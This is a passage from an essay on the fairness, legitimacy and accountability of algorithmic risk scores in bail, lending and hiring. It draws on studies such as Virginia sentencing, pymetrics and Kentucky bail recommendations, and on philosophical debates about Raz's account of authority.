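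Defenders of the tool can answer that these averages come from different mixes of people. If more members of group A have records that indicate high risk, a single standard will also flag more of its harmless members, without treating anyone differently because of race. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination if the scores measure real risk. It is weaker if they measure arrests, because heavier policing of one group could produce the difference in *p*, and the tool would still have predictive parity.

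The size of the harm also depends on what a court does with a flag. Chouldechova notes that some tools direct help to high-risk people. If flagged defendants received a bus pass and a reminder call instead of 30 days in jail, group A's harmless members would have much less to complain about.

### Are human decisions any fairer?

People who defend algorithms against these charges usually point out that judges discriminate too, and that a rule is easier for a court to inspect and correct than a judge is. In the New York simulation, the algorithm jailed fewer Black and Hispanic defendants while reducing missed court dates.

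The evidence from Virginia supports part of this reply. Judges there used their discretion to protect young defendants, but they also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The study found that the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, but that racial bias persisted. So we can't assume that every time judges depart from a score, they are responding to a good reason that the score leaves out.

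Making the tool binding might not have helped, though. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where it seemed to have the most influence. Their simulations of full compliance suggest that disparities might have increased slightly, although this result isn't robust.

The claim about correction is stronger. Outsiders found the fault in the health algorithm, and a new target removed most of it, at least in testing. No one could retrain several hundred doctors that quickly. But correction depends on somebody looking for the fault in the right place. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, a company whose software recommends job applicants based on how they play a set of online games. The software's target is also a proxy. For each job, the model learns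 to tell at least 50 current employees from random people in pymetrics's database, so it favours applicants who resemble the existing staff.

Under American employment guidelines, a hiring process attracts scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all of pymetrics' clients, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The company had tried to remove bias from every model, and its own published analysis of the combined figures had found no problem.

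### More accurate mortgages

Better prediction can benefit some groups less than others. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2023) used data on American mortgages to compare traditional statistical models of default with machine learning. The machine learning models predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from them.

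This can happen even if a model never uses race and gets everybody's risk right. Fuster and colleagues illustrate it with a curve and a straight line. To use invented numbers, suppose that the half of borrowers in the middle of some financial scale have a 2% risk of default, and the quarter at each end have a 6% risk. The older model can fit only a straight line, which can't rise at both ends, so it gives everyone the average risk of 4%. The newer model can fit a curve, so it gives the correct figures of 2% and 6%.

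Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 70% of one group is at the ends of the scale, compared with 30% of the other. Under the old model, both groups had an average estimated risk of 4%. Under the new one, the average is 4.8% for the more varied group and 3.2% for the other. If lenders price loans by risk, the more varied group now pays more and the other pays less.

The results for actual mortgages are mixed. Fuster and colleagues report in a VoxEU column that machine learning benefits disadvantaged groups in mortgage approvals, but has strongly unequal effects on the interest rates of approved borrowers. FinRegLab, summarising the same research, says that approvals would probably rise in every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. A family that the old model would have turned away may be glad of an expensive loan, but one that would have got a cheaper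 loan under the old model is worse off.

The second family may not have been wronged, since its old price was based on an underestimate of its risk. Its complaint is weaker than that of a sick patient the health algorithm passed over. The study compares two generations of statistical models, so it doesn't show whether human loan officers would have been fairer than either. But it undermines any general assumption that everyone will share the benefits of greater accuracy.

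### The same errors, over and over

The errors discussed so far could occur even if only one court or lender used the algorithm. Binding force adds another harm when the same model replaces many decision-makers. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, a good borrower who applies to all three has a 0.8% chance of being refused by all of them (0.2³). If all three follow one model, her chance rises to 20%, even though each lender is as accurate as before.

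Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, writing in 2022 about "algorithmic leviathans", argued that it can shut people out of a whole sector of opportunity. They think this is wrong even if the excluded people don't belong to the same race, gender or other recognised group. The writer Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications were repeatedly rejected. He learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for signs of a mental health condition.

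*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) argues that the worry about many employers using the same algorithm is overstated. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the employers use one ranking or ninety, though sharing a ranking changes which ten. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available and the runner-up may now be top of the list.

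This is convincing where the number of places is fixed, but bail has no fixed number of releases, and a judge compares each defendant with a standard rather than with other defendants. Hedden and Raghavan accept that, where firms hire anyone above a fixed score, a candidate is more likely to be hired somewhere if the firms use different algorithms. Lending often works this way too, but the extra chances that help good borrowers also help people who will default. Suppose each of the three lenders also wrongly accepts 20% of bad borrowers. If their errors are independent, about 49% of bad borrowers who apply to all three will get a loan from at least one, compared with 20% under the single model.

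Monoculture can also reduce overall accuracy, even when the shared algorithm is better than each of those it replaces. Raghavan had shown this in 2021 with Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the New York bail study. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other. Suppose there are two good candidates and one bad one, and any ranking puts the bad candidate first one time in six, second two times in six and last three times in six. If both firms use the same ranking, they hire the top two people on it, so they hire the bad candidate half the time. If their rankings are independent, the first firm hires her one time in six. Otherwise the second firm chooses between her and one good candidate, and picks her one time in three. The firms then hire the bad candidate about 44% of the time (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3).

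A slightly better shared ranking that put her last 55% of the time would still lead to a bad hire 45% of the time, yet each firm could rationally prefer it to its own ranking. Hedden and Raghavan reply that averaging many algorithms into one could keep the benefit of their variety, though they doubt whether this is practical. It would also mean that every firm gives a person the same verdict. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies another possible remedy, in which firms that share an algorithm choose strategically whom to interview instead of all pursuing the top scorers. Firms can do this only if they don't treat the scores as final.

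Bommasani and colleagues provide the first large measurement of repeated rejection by deployed hiring algorithms. Their data cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers that used pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. The company kept each applicant's results on its assessment games and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor performance counted in every application during that period. Its models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four (0.418⁴), but 10% were. Among people who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. For every number of applications, the rate of total rejection was higher than a more careful estimate of what chance would produce.

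This is good evidence that rejections cluster, but weaker evidence that those rejections are mistakes. Some applicants may suit few of these jobs, and independent recruiters would tend to turn them down too. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict performance at work. For comparison, they used a study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejection there was no more common than chance would predict, but the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removes most of the reason for independent employers to reject the same ones.

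The exclusion was also not total. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The 15 extra applications are a burden for someone who needs a job this month.

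### What could justify this to the people who lose?

Imagine 100 people who would never miss court or commit a crime, each of whom is arrested three times and sees a different judge each time. A judge deciding alone wrongly jails 15 in every 100 such people, and the judges' errors are independent. The tool wrongly jails only 10, but it uses the same few facts each time, so the same 10 people are jailed after all three arrests.

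| | Wrongful jailings | People jailed at least once | People jailed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 45 | about 39 | fewer than 1 |
| Binding tool | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The tool prevents a third of the wrongful jailings and never jails 90 of the people, but it jails the other ten every time. Real judges share some prejudices, so their errors would overlap more than they do here, and the contrast would be less sharp.

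One way to justify the tool to the ten is to ask what they would have chosen before they knew who they were. Each of the 100 would have expected 0.45 wrongful jailings from the judges and 0.3 from the tool, so all of them would have had reason to choose the tool. This argument is strongest when nobody can tell in advance whom the tool will get wrong. But a risk score depends on recorded facts, and a 19-year-old with two missed hearings already knows that those facts count against him. He was never in a position to gain from the tool, and telling him that he might have been someone else gives him little reason to accept it.

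Creel applies contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that a system is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. On this view, small benefits to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a serious burden on one. She argues that excluded people could reasonably reject monoculture if there is a feasible, cheap alternative that reduces repeated exclusion without just moving it onto others. She proposes that firms add some randomness to their decisions.

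Hedden and Raghavan object that the case for lotteries is clearest when people have equal claims, whereas some job applicants are better qualified than others. This objection has less force in bail, because our 100 people would all behave well and have equally good claims to go home. But a lottery would do them little good as a group. Going back to the judges' scattered errors would mean 15 more wrongful jailings, and choosing ten different harmless people each time would only move the burden. It would be better to find out what the ten have in common and collect facts that distinguish them from people who do miss court. If a court could easily do that and hasn't, the ten have a strong complaint. If nobody knows how, their complaint against the tool is weaker, though they may still object to being jailed on a prediction at all.

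Raz's normal justification thesis can accommodate some of these complaints. A tool that doesn't account for a young offender's reduced blame, or that treats low spending as a sign of good health, may fail to help officials act on their reasons. The thesis can also cover racial fairness. A judge has a reason not to discriminate, so a tool that made her discriminate would pass the test only if it were better in other respects.

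The complaint about repetition, by contrast, is about the judges' combined decisions. Each of the three judges wrongly jails 10 people instead of 15 by following the tool, so each acts better on her own reasons, and none of them jails the same person twice. The repetition appears only across their courts. Similarly, Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms each do better by using the shared ranking, but together they hire weaker candidates. Raz's test applies to one subject's decisions at a time, so every judge in the county could pass it while the county's courts kept sending the same ten people to jail.

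Even if fairness across hearings is among the reasons that apply to a judge, she usually cannot know who bears the tool's errors outside her own courtroom. The court system knows, or could find out, and it also chose the tool. The ten therefore have a complaint against the court system even if every judge was right to follow the recommendation.

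## Does better judgment give anyone a right to bind others?

Suppose a tool has none of the faults described so far. It predicts the right outcome, its errors don't repeatedly affect the same people, and the court has checked that its judges make fewer mistakes by following the tool than by weighing its advice or ignoring it. The tool would fully satisfy the normal justification thesis. Several philosophers would still deny that it has a right to bind the judges. They disagree with Raz about what a right to direct other people consists of, so a better tool wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

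### Being right and being in charge

Imagine that you invest well and care about a friend who spends impulsively and puts his savings into risky schemes. You would manage his money better than he does, but as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* points out, you have no right to take it over.

Himma makes the same point against Raz. He rejects the normal justification thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a test of a state's legitimacy. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "she is an expert" to "she is in charge" the *expert/boss fallacy*. He grants that some people know better than others about politics, but he thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens can disagree about who the experts are.

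Raz can agree about the friend. In *The Problem of Authority*, he pairs the normal justification thesis with the independence condition, which excludes matters people ought to decide for themselves, and how to spend your own money is largely such a matter. He can also deny committing the fallacy Estlund describes, because he doesn't infer authority from expertise alone. On his view, even the country's most knowledgeable economist has no authority over people who would do no better by treating her instructions as binding.

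These replies are more convincing in the judge's case than in the friend's. A judge has no personal right to jail the wrong people, so she can't complain, as the friend could, that someone is interfering in her affairs. Estlund's worry about identifying experts is also weaker where we can use court records to check who predicts missed hearings best, but it still applies to deciding how much risk justifies jail.

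But even if the judge has no claim to decide for herself, it doesn't follow that anyone else may decide for her. In the first section's example, she decided 70 cases in 100 correctly on her own and would have decided 78 correctly by following the tool. Suppose a rival firm's tool would raise her score to 77, and the two tools disagree about a defendant. She would do better by following either tool than by judging alone, so each passes Raz's test, yet she can't obey both. Raz could answer that only the more accurate tool binds her. Then authority over the county's judges would pass to a third firm as soon as it launched a tool that scored 79 and the judges could find out about it.

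*Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) quotes a better answer from Raz's earlier work. He thought a political authority could usually be legitimate only if it had effective power and people already recognised it to some degree, because much of its value lies in coordinating them. On this view, the tool that binds the judges is the one their court actually uses. That is sensible, but it means accuracy only makes a tool a candidate for authority, and which candidate has authority depends on something else.

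### Whom the judge answers to

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that Raz's test leaves out accountability. If someone's foot is on yours, you have the standing to demand that he move it and to blame him if he doesn't. A bystander can demand it too, as a member of the moral community. Neither of you gets this standing by knowing more than he does.

Darwall thinks that authority, valid demands, accountability and the reasons that demands create all imply one another. Nobody can derive any of them from facts that don't involve one of the others. The benefits of obeying someone are therefore the *wrong kind of reason* for thinking he has authority. Similarly, even if John Stuart Mill was right that protecting certain rights makes people happier, that wouldn't show that people have those rights.

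Darwall imagines a man who would do well to treat his alarm clock's recorded order, "You must get out of bed now!", as binding. Raz's test seems to give the clock authority over him. But if the man goes back to sleep, he has nobody to answer to, and Darwall denies that the order ever displaced his reasons for staying in bed. Darwall thinks hiring a person to stand by the bed and give the order would make no difference. Similarly, a judge who overrides a bail tool's risk score may have to answer to the defendant, a victim or a higher court, but not to the software.

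Raz replied that he was explaining the power to impose *new* duties, which governments claim over their subjects and parents over their children. He thought Darwall was instead asking when people may demand that others perform duties they already have. Star and Delmas think the disagreement is real, because both men claim to explain the ordinary idea of authority. They side with Raz on Darwall's counterexamples.

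Star and Delmas imagine a life coach who orders a client to get up at seven. A client who stays in bed may not wrong anyone, but we can still criticise him as imprudent, and they think this is enough to make the coach's orders binding. They suspect that people hesitate over such cases because outsiders rarely know what is good for another adult. They expect the hesitation to disappear if we imagine a teacher who does know and a student with good grounds for believing it. They even suggest that an alarm clock could have authority, but leave the full argument for another occasion.

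A defender of Darwall can say that the coach has authority only because the client hired him. A stranger who secretly gathered the same information and gave the same instructions would have none. Star and Delmas reply that the difference is trust, since the client has good reason to trust the coach but not the stranger. But the coach has both a contract and the client's justified trust, so comparing him with the stranger can't show which one gives him authority.

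Someone can have better judgment without having a right to bind others. Suppose a university publishes an excellent trial showing that the county's judges would do better to follow its free tool, then posts a recommendation for every defendant online, though nobody at the court asked for it. A judge who never looks at the website may be acting unwisely, but it would be odd to say she has disobeyed the university.

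Star and Delmas could accept that, because they use a minimal idea of practical authority, in which an authority is whatever a person really ought to follow when deciding how to act. The university's tool could have authority in this sense even if nobody were entitled to make the judge use it or to discipline her for refusing. But people who want an algorithm to bind judges usually also want a court to have those powers, and they need a further argument to justify that.

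### Taking responsibility for a command

In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams keeps Raz's test but adds conditions that whoever gives the orders must meet. When a stranger in the street tells a smoker to stop smoking, a common response is "Just who do you think you are?" The smoker may know that the advice is good, but he is objecting that the stranger has no standing to give him orders.

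Adams argues that one person has authority over another only if four conditions hold. The subject must already have a duty serious enough to outweigh her right to decide for herself. She must be more likely to fulfil that duty by following the other person's commands than by following her own judgment, which is essentially Raz's test. The person in command must understand and accept the responsibility of commanding her. That person must also be trustworthy enough, given how vulnerable the subject becomes by deferring, where being trustworthy means being competent and committed to the right reasons.

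Suppose you are walking with a doctor, far from any help, and you find badly injured hikers. You have a duty to help them, and Adams thinks you must do what the doctor says. If the doctor were instead mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, you could still learn from her instructions, but you should check each one yourself, however skilled she is.

A bail tool can meet the first two conditions, since the judge has a duty to decide well and would fulfil it better by following the tool. It can't meet the third, because a formula can't understand or accept anything. It is less clear whether the tool can be trustworthy. The doctor's motives matter largely because they affect what she will tell you next. A fixed formula has no motives, and a court that has tested it knows how it will score the next defendant. But the vendor has motives and may be able to change the formula after the test.

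A follower of Raz could ask why authority should require anyone to accept responsibility. If the judge acts better by obeying, she does so whether or not the person in command accepts responsibility. Adams considers a similar objection, that accepting responsibility is only part of commanding *well*, and answers that some powers do depend on accepting duties. For example, parents who abuse their children lose their parental powers.

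The comparison with parents is persuasive when someone claims that others must obey him. It doesn't show that the judge should ignore the tool, and Adams wouldn't say so. A government that recognises no responsibilities to its citizens lacks authority over them, but they may still have to follow its guidelines on storing industrial chemicals, because these describe what is safe. A judge could likewise follow an accurate tool because it gives good information, without treating its output as an order.

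### When procedure matters as well as expertise

The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz thinks the normal justification thesis suits doctors and music teachers better than governments. A patient has no reason to care whether his doctor read the research herself or asked an expert, as long as she makes the best decisions about his care. But citizens do care how a government reaches its decisions. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that a government is less legitimate if officials decide in secret or the electoral system leaves some people without a voice, even when its decisions are good. Experts are harder to identify in moral and political matters than in medicine, so treating people as equals requires letting them take part.

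One Razian reply is that people have reason to respect fair procedures, so the normal justification thesis already covers procedure. Hershovitz answers that the thesis would then fit whichever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true, and would have no content of its own. He adds that Raz's test concerns the reasons that bear on the matter at hand. A rule about prescription drugs passes the test if people make better decisions about drugs by following it, whether or not the right people wrote it.

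Raz conceded that participation is valuable in itself and may justify somewhat worse decisions, but he also held that democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to make sound decisions. Hershovitz accepts that a fair procedure would lose its claim to obedience if its results were consistently disastrous. The two differ mainly over how much decision quality to give up for participation.

For a bail tool, this matters more in setting the cut-off than in predicting risk. Hardly anyone would want a vote on how strongly past missed hearings predict future ones, but statisticians have no special standing to decide where the cut-off should be. A county that chose it openly, through officials voters could remove, would have a reply to Hershovitz that it would lack if it used the vendor's default, even if the default were the better choice.

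In a later paper, *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz considers roles such as chef, teacher and parent. He argues that being able to do what an authority does isn't enough to make someone an authority. We also have to justify the practice to which the role belongs. A judge and the chief judge who supervises her hold such roles, but a risk score doesn't, even though it is useful in a courtroom.

Raz could respond that his test applies to a practice as a whole, because we justify a practice by how well it serves people. That reasonable answer would justify a court and its offices, but it would extend to the tool only if someone could show that the court had given the tool a place in the practice.

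### Authority that belongs to the court

Many of these objections depend on the fact that a tool can't hold an office, answer for an order or accept responsibility, but a court can do all three. The best response is therefore that the tool neither has nor needs authority, because a judge who follows it is obeying the court that adopted it. Similarly, a traffic light has no authority over drivers. Their duty to stop at red comes from whoever makes the traffic rules, and the light only shows them what those rules require at that moment.

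Adams's account of institutions supports this. In this account, authority belongs to the institution as a whole, which delegates it to officials. An individual bureaucrat needn't be trustworthy if the system around her is, including the rules that stop her from abusing her position. An environmental agency becomes competent by employing scientists and organising itself so that their knowledge shapes its directives. A court could presumably use a formula in much the same way. Darwall's objection also loses much of its force, since a judge who refused to follow the tool would be answerable to the court.

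Some writers are fairly sympathetic to automated government. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, begins with John Danaher's warning that "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, may threaten legitimacy because people can't understand how the decisions are made. He argues that this threat has troubling implications for social justice, but also that governments seem to have good reasons to rely on algorithmic decision support. If a government has a duty to decide well, not using a much better tool needs some justification too.

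Good reasons to use a tool don't establish who may impose it, however. Lazar sets separate standards for *what* power is used for, *how* it is used and *who* uses it. A tool that prevents both missed hearings and needless jailing does well on the first. The second includes treating like cases alike and letting people contest decisions. The third requires whoever exercises the power to have the authority within the institution to do so.

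Lazar illustrates the third standard with phone apps for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps could work well on most phones only with a system designed by Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support tracing by health workers. Lazar thinks this decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, even though the companies may have struck the right balance.

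Doing well on the first two standards can't make up for failing the third, though it may be a reason to tolerate the failure. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* gives the example of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The state was justified in enforcing them because they prevented murders, but the regime was still illegitimate. By the same reasoning, a hospital might be right to keep using a tool that saves lives even if nobody had the authority to impose it, but staff and patients would still have grounds to object to how it was imposed.

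In that paper, Stone and Mittelstadt also explain how a legitimate body can automate illegitimately. An institution needs a new justification when automation changes who holds a power or what the power is, but not every time it uses a power it already has. Stone and Mittelstadt think COMPAS changed both. Its maker gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state, and judges could rely on scores that made their use of power more complex and opaque. Lazar notes that people could once influence bail across several American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS could affect thousands of cases by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

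This argument needs a limit, because courts have always depended on outsiders. A laboratory that tests a defendant for drugs influences the judge's decision, and few people would say that it needs democratic approval. But the laboratory doesn't decide how much drug use justifies jail, whereas a vendor that sets the cut-off for "detain" decides how much risk justifies detention. The comparison with traffic lights works only if the court, or some other public body, has made the rules that the tool applies.

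### Adoption by decision and by habit

The law on who may adopt a binding tool differs from place to place, but the arguments above suggest that an adoption is valid only if the body making it has the power to bind judges on the matter. A court's managers may be entitled to buy software, but if a statute leaves bail to the judge, that doesn't entitle them to take the decision away from her. Perhaps only the legislature can do that.

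That body would also have to decide that the recommendations *bind* judges, not just that judges should see them, and specify exceptions, such as when the clerk has attached the wrong man's file. It would need to choose or knowingly approve the outcome the tool predicts and the cut-off it uses. If the vendor later changed the formula, the court would need to approve the new version, because otherwise its judges would be following a tool that nobody had adopted. On Adams's view, the institution must accept responsibility for the results, so it would have to monitor the tool and be able to withdraw it.

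For public decisions, Stone and Mittelstadt see more promise in democratic authorisation than in consent, since a defendant can't take his case to a court that doesn't use the tool. Democratic authorisation gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and on what terms. It doesn't guarantee good choices, and a legislature could legitimately adopt a mediocre tool.

Even a valid adoption would settle only whether the judge must follow the recommendation, not whether the court may use force against the defendant. Raz pointed out that someone who locks up people with dangerous diseases to protect the public may be justified in using force without having authority over them.

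*De facto* binding force usually involves no adoption of this kind. In the bail judge's court, the only official decision was that the tool would advise and she would decide. Her habit of deferring is therefore unauthorised and conflicts with that decision.

One could argue that the court has tacitly adopted the tool, because its managers know that judges accept nearly every recommendation and don't intervene. Customs sometimes acquire authority without a vote, and a widespread habit provides some of the recognition and effective power that Raz thought political authority needs. But the managers never had power over bail, and they don't gain it by letting the habit continue, though they do share responsibility for it. The legislature may have that power, but it might not know about the habit.

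The court also should not treat a lack of objections as approval. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people become more reluctant to reconsider whether an institution is legitimate as it becomes part of daily life.

Adams notes that an official can exercise authority by accident, for instance by stamping an order she didn't mean to stamp. The order can still count because the institution's rules determine what a stamp means, whatever she intended. This counts against treating a court's habitual use of an advisory tool as tacit adoption, even though it shows that authority can be exercised unintentionally, because under the court's rules the tool's recommendation is advice.

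The judge's orders may still be valid, since she has the power to sign them. But suppose a judge signs whatever her brother-in-law suggests, and he is usually right. He then holds a power over other people's freedom that nobody gave him, and the judge, who was supposed to exercise it, no longer does. The court could tell her to decide for herself, or the legislature could create an official post for someone with his skills. Until one of them acts, his good record doesn't make the arrangement legitimate.

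### Lenders and employers

A private firm can bind its own staff more easily than a court's managers can bind a judge. Adams bases an employer's authority on consent, because employees take on a duty to abide by a job's terms when they accept it. The car-loan company could therefore have told its underwriters to accept the software's decisions, just as it could set their hours.

An employee's consent has limits, since she can't sign away other people's rights. A hospital can require its doctors to use a diagnostic tool, but their contract doesn't cancel a doctor's duties to her patient. If she has strong evidence that the tool is wrong about him, she can't justify harming him by saying her employer told her to follow it. An underwriter has fewer such duties to applicants, though he still mustn't deceive them or discriminate against them.

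A lender that refuses a loan doesn't exercise authority over the applicant in Raz's sense, because it declines to lend its own money without ordering him to do anything. But it still has power over him, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing law may already make such power legitimate. A firm that uses software to set loan terms or screen job applicants may need no new justification if the software doesn't change who decides or the kind of decision.

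A firm that lets a vendor's choices govern what happens to applicants can appeal to their consent only if that consent is informed and voluntary. Applicants often don't know that software is assessing them, and if every lender uses it, they can't go elsewhere. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people who are already poor or marginalised tend to have the fewest alternatives, and conclude that consent could at best legitimate low-stakes uses.

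An employer's right to choose its own staff also covers only its own jobs. Each of the 156 employers that used pymetrics could turn down an applicant, but none had a right to determine his chances with the other 155. A vendor whose models screen applicants for all of them can affect those chances, but combining its clients' separate rights doesn't give it the right to do so.

Lazar suggests that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it comes from them. By that standard, a shop that uses a quiz to choose weekend staff needs little authority beyond its ordinary rights as an employer. A credit score that nearly every lender follows is closer to a public institution, even if a private company owns it, so there is a stronger case for public control over what it measures and how lenders may use it.

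## Who must explain and answer for a decision the algorithm has in effect made?

A lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her, the company told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to say which facts it had counted or how heavily it had weighted them, calling this a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Her dispute led to the 2023 judgment *OQ v Land Hessen* by the CJEU, the European Union's highest court.

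The lender officially made the decision, but it couldn't have explained the score either because, as the German court that referred the case pointed out, a lender doesn't have the details behind it. The company that knew the reasons denied making the decision. Any advisory score with *de facto* binding force, however accurate, can leave people unable to get an explanation from the scorer or the lender.

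### Secrecy, complexity and unexplained use

An algorithm can be a "black box" because of trade secrecy, technical complexity or an institution's silence about how it uses the tool. Each cause needs a different remedy, but people often use the term without saying which one they mean.

When a tool is a trade secret, somebody knows how it works but won't tell. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, whose formula belongs to the company that makes it. A court could end this kind of opacity by refusing to buy any tool whose formula the court can't disclose.

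Disclosure, even of the whole model, wouldn't help a defendant much if the problem is technical complexity. A machine-learning model can depend on a huge number of relations between variables, and its results may jump or change direction as those variables change, in ways that even experts find hard to follow.

A court can fail to explain how it used a score, regardless of how the software works. It might not tell a defendant that the judge saw a score, where the cut-off lies, who chose the cut-off, or how much the score affected the decision.

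A simple points-based tool avoids only technical complexity. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but a company can still keep the checklist secret, and a court can use a published checklist without disclosing how it affected the decision. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, officials scored defendants by adding up points for yes-or-no questions. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An official then phoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the points and set bail within a few minutes. The court's data don't show what the two discussed on each call, so even a defendant who knew every weight in the formula might not have found out whether his score affected the bail decision.

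### How a recommendation moves the blame

The Kentucky tool also provides some of the best evidence on why judges follow advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from that period. At first, judges could hear a defendant's risk level without a recommendation. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The risk formula stayed the same, so the recommendation contained no new forecast.

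Albright compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now had a recommendation in their favour, and for high-risk defendants, who had none. The new law increased lenient decisions for the low- and moderate-risk group by about 50%. Part of this increase could have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and she adjusted her results for the rest. For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

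Lenient decisions also rose, by about 15 percentage points, for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. In Albright's model, the judge weighs the blame she risks by releasing a defendant against the burden on her of keeping him in jail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misbehaving, and she would suffer 10 units of blame if he did. The expected burden of releasing him is 2 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which would be a burden of 3 units, so its expected burden is 1.5 units and she demands money. Once the state recommends release, she can say she followed its advice, and the possible blame falls to 6 units. The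 expected burden of releasing him falls to 1.2 units, so she lets him go, although she thinks he is exactly as risky as before.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

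Fear of blame can push judges towards detention too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. If a judge releases a defendant against such advice and the defendant commits a crime, her opponent can easily attack her for it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal, partly because a defendant who committed a lethal crime had been given low bail that was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

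The election study doesn't by itself show that judges were using the tool as cover, since judges who simply became harsher before elections would produce a similar pattern. But an approaching election doesn't make a tool more accurate, so if the same score gets a man jailed in the week before the vote and released a month later, accuracy can't explain the advice's extra force before the vote.

Moving responsibility away from the judge isn't always wrong. In Kentucky, about 90% of defendants fell below the cut-off for high risk, whereas judges had previously been lenient in only 32% of cases. The legislature set the cut-off at 14 and should answer for that choice. To match the judges' previous practice, it would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. The state's pretrial service should answer for the formula it built, the official on the phone for the facts he reported, and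 the judge for applying the result to the person in front of her.

A problem arises when the judge is no longer responsible for a decision and nobody else is either. The judge says she followed the recommendation, the court's managers say she was free to reject it, and the vendor says it supplied only a score. All three may be telling the truth. Lazar therefore thinks an explanation must include an audit trail showing what each person contributed and who authorized them to do it. With a vendor's tool, the trail should at least end at the court that chose to use it.

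### What explanation is for

Lazar's main argument for explanation is political. He thinks that when someone uses a system to govern people in high-stakes matters, those people must be able to find out whether the power is within its proper limits and held by the right people. He calls this the *publicity requirement*. He holds this view partly because people don't live as equals if they can't tell whether those in power are treating them as equals. He also compares authorising a power to giving consent. Consent means little if you don't know what you are agreeing to, and you can't withdraw it unless you know it is still in force.

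Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up a wrapper that you didn't drop. The town did appoint her, but she can't prove this to anyone, and Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority.

A badge would solve the constable's problem without explaining how she makes decisions. Lazar's Australian example is a better argument for explaining decisions. An automated system known as Robodebt sent out thousands of notices demanding that people repay welfare benefits. A class action later revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, her income looks like a steady $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have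 been earning while she claimed. She can see the mistake immediately if she knows the rule, but she may doubt her own memory if she knows only that a computer has found a debt.

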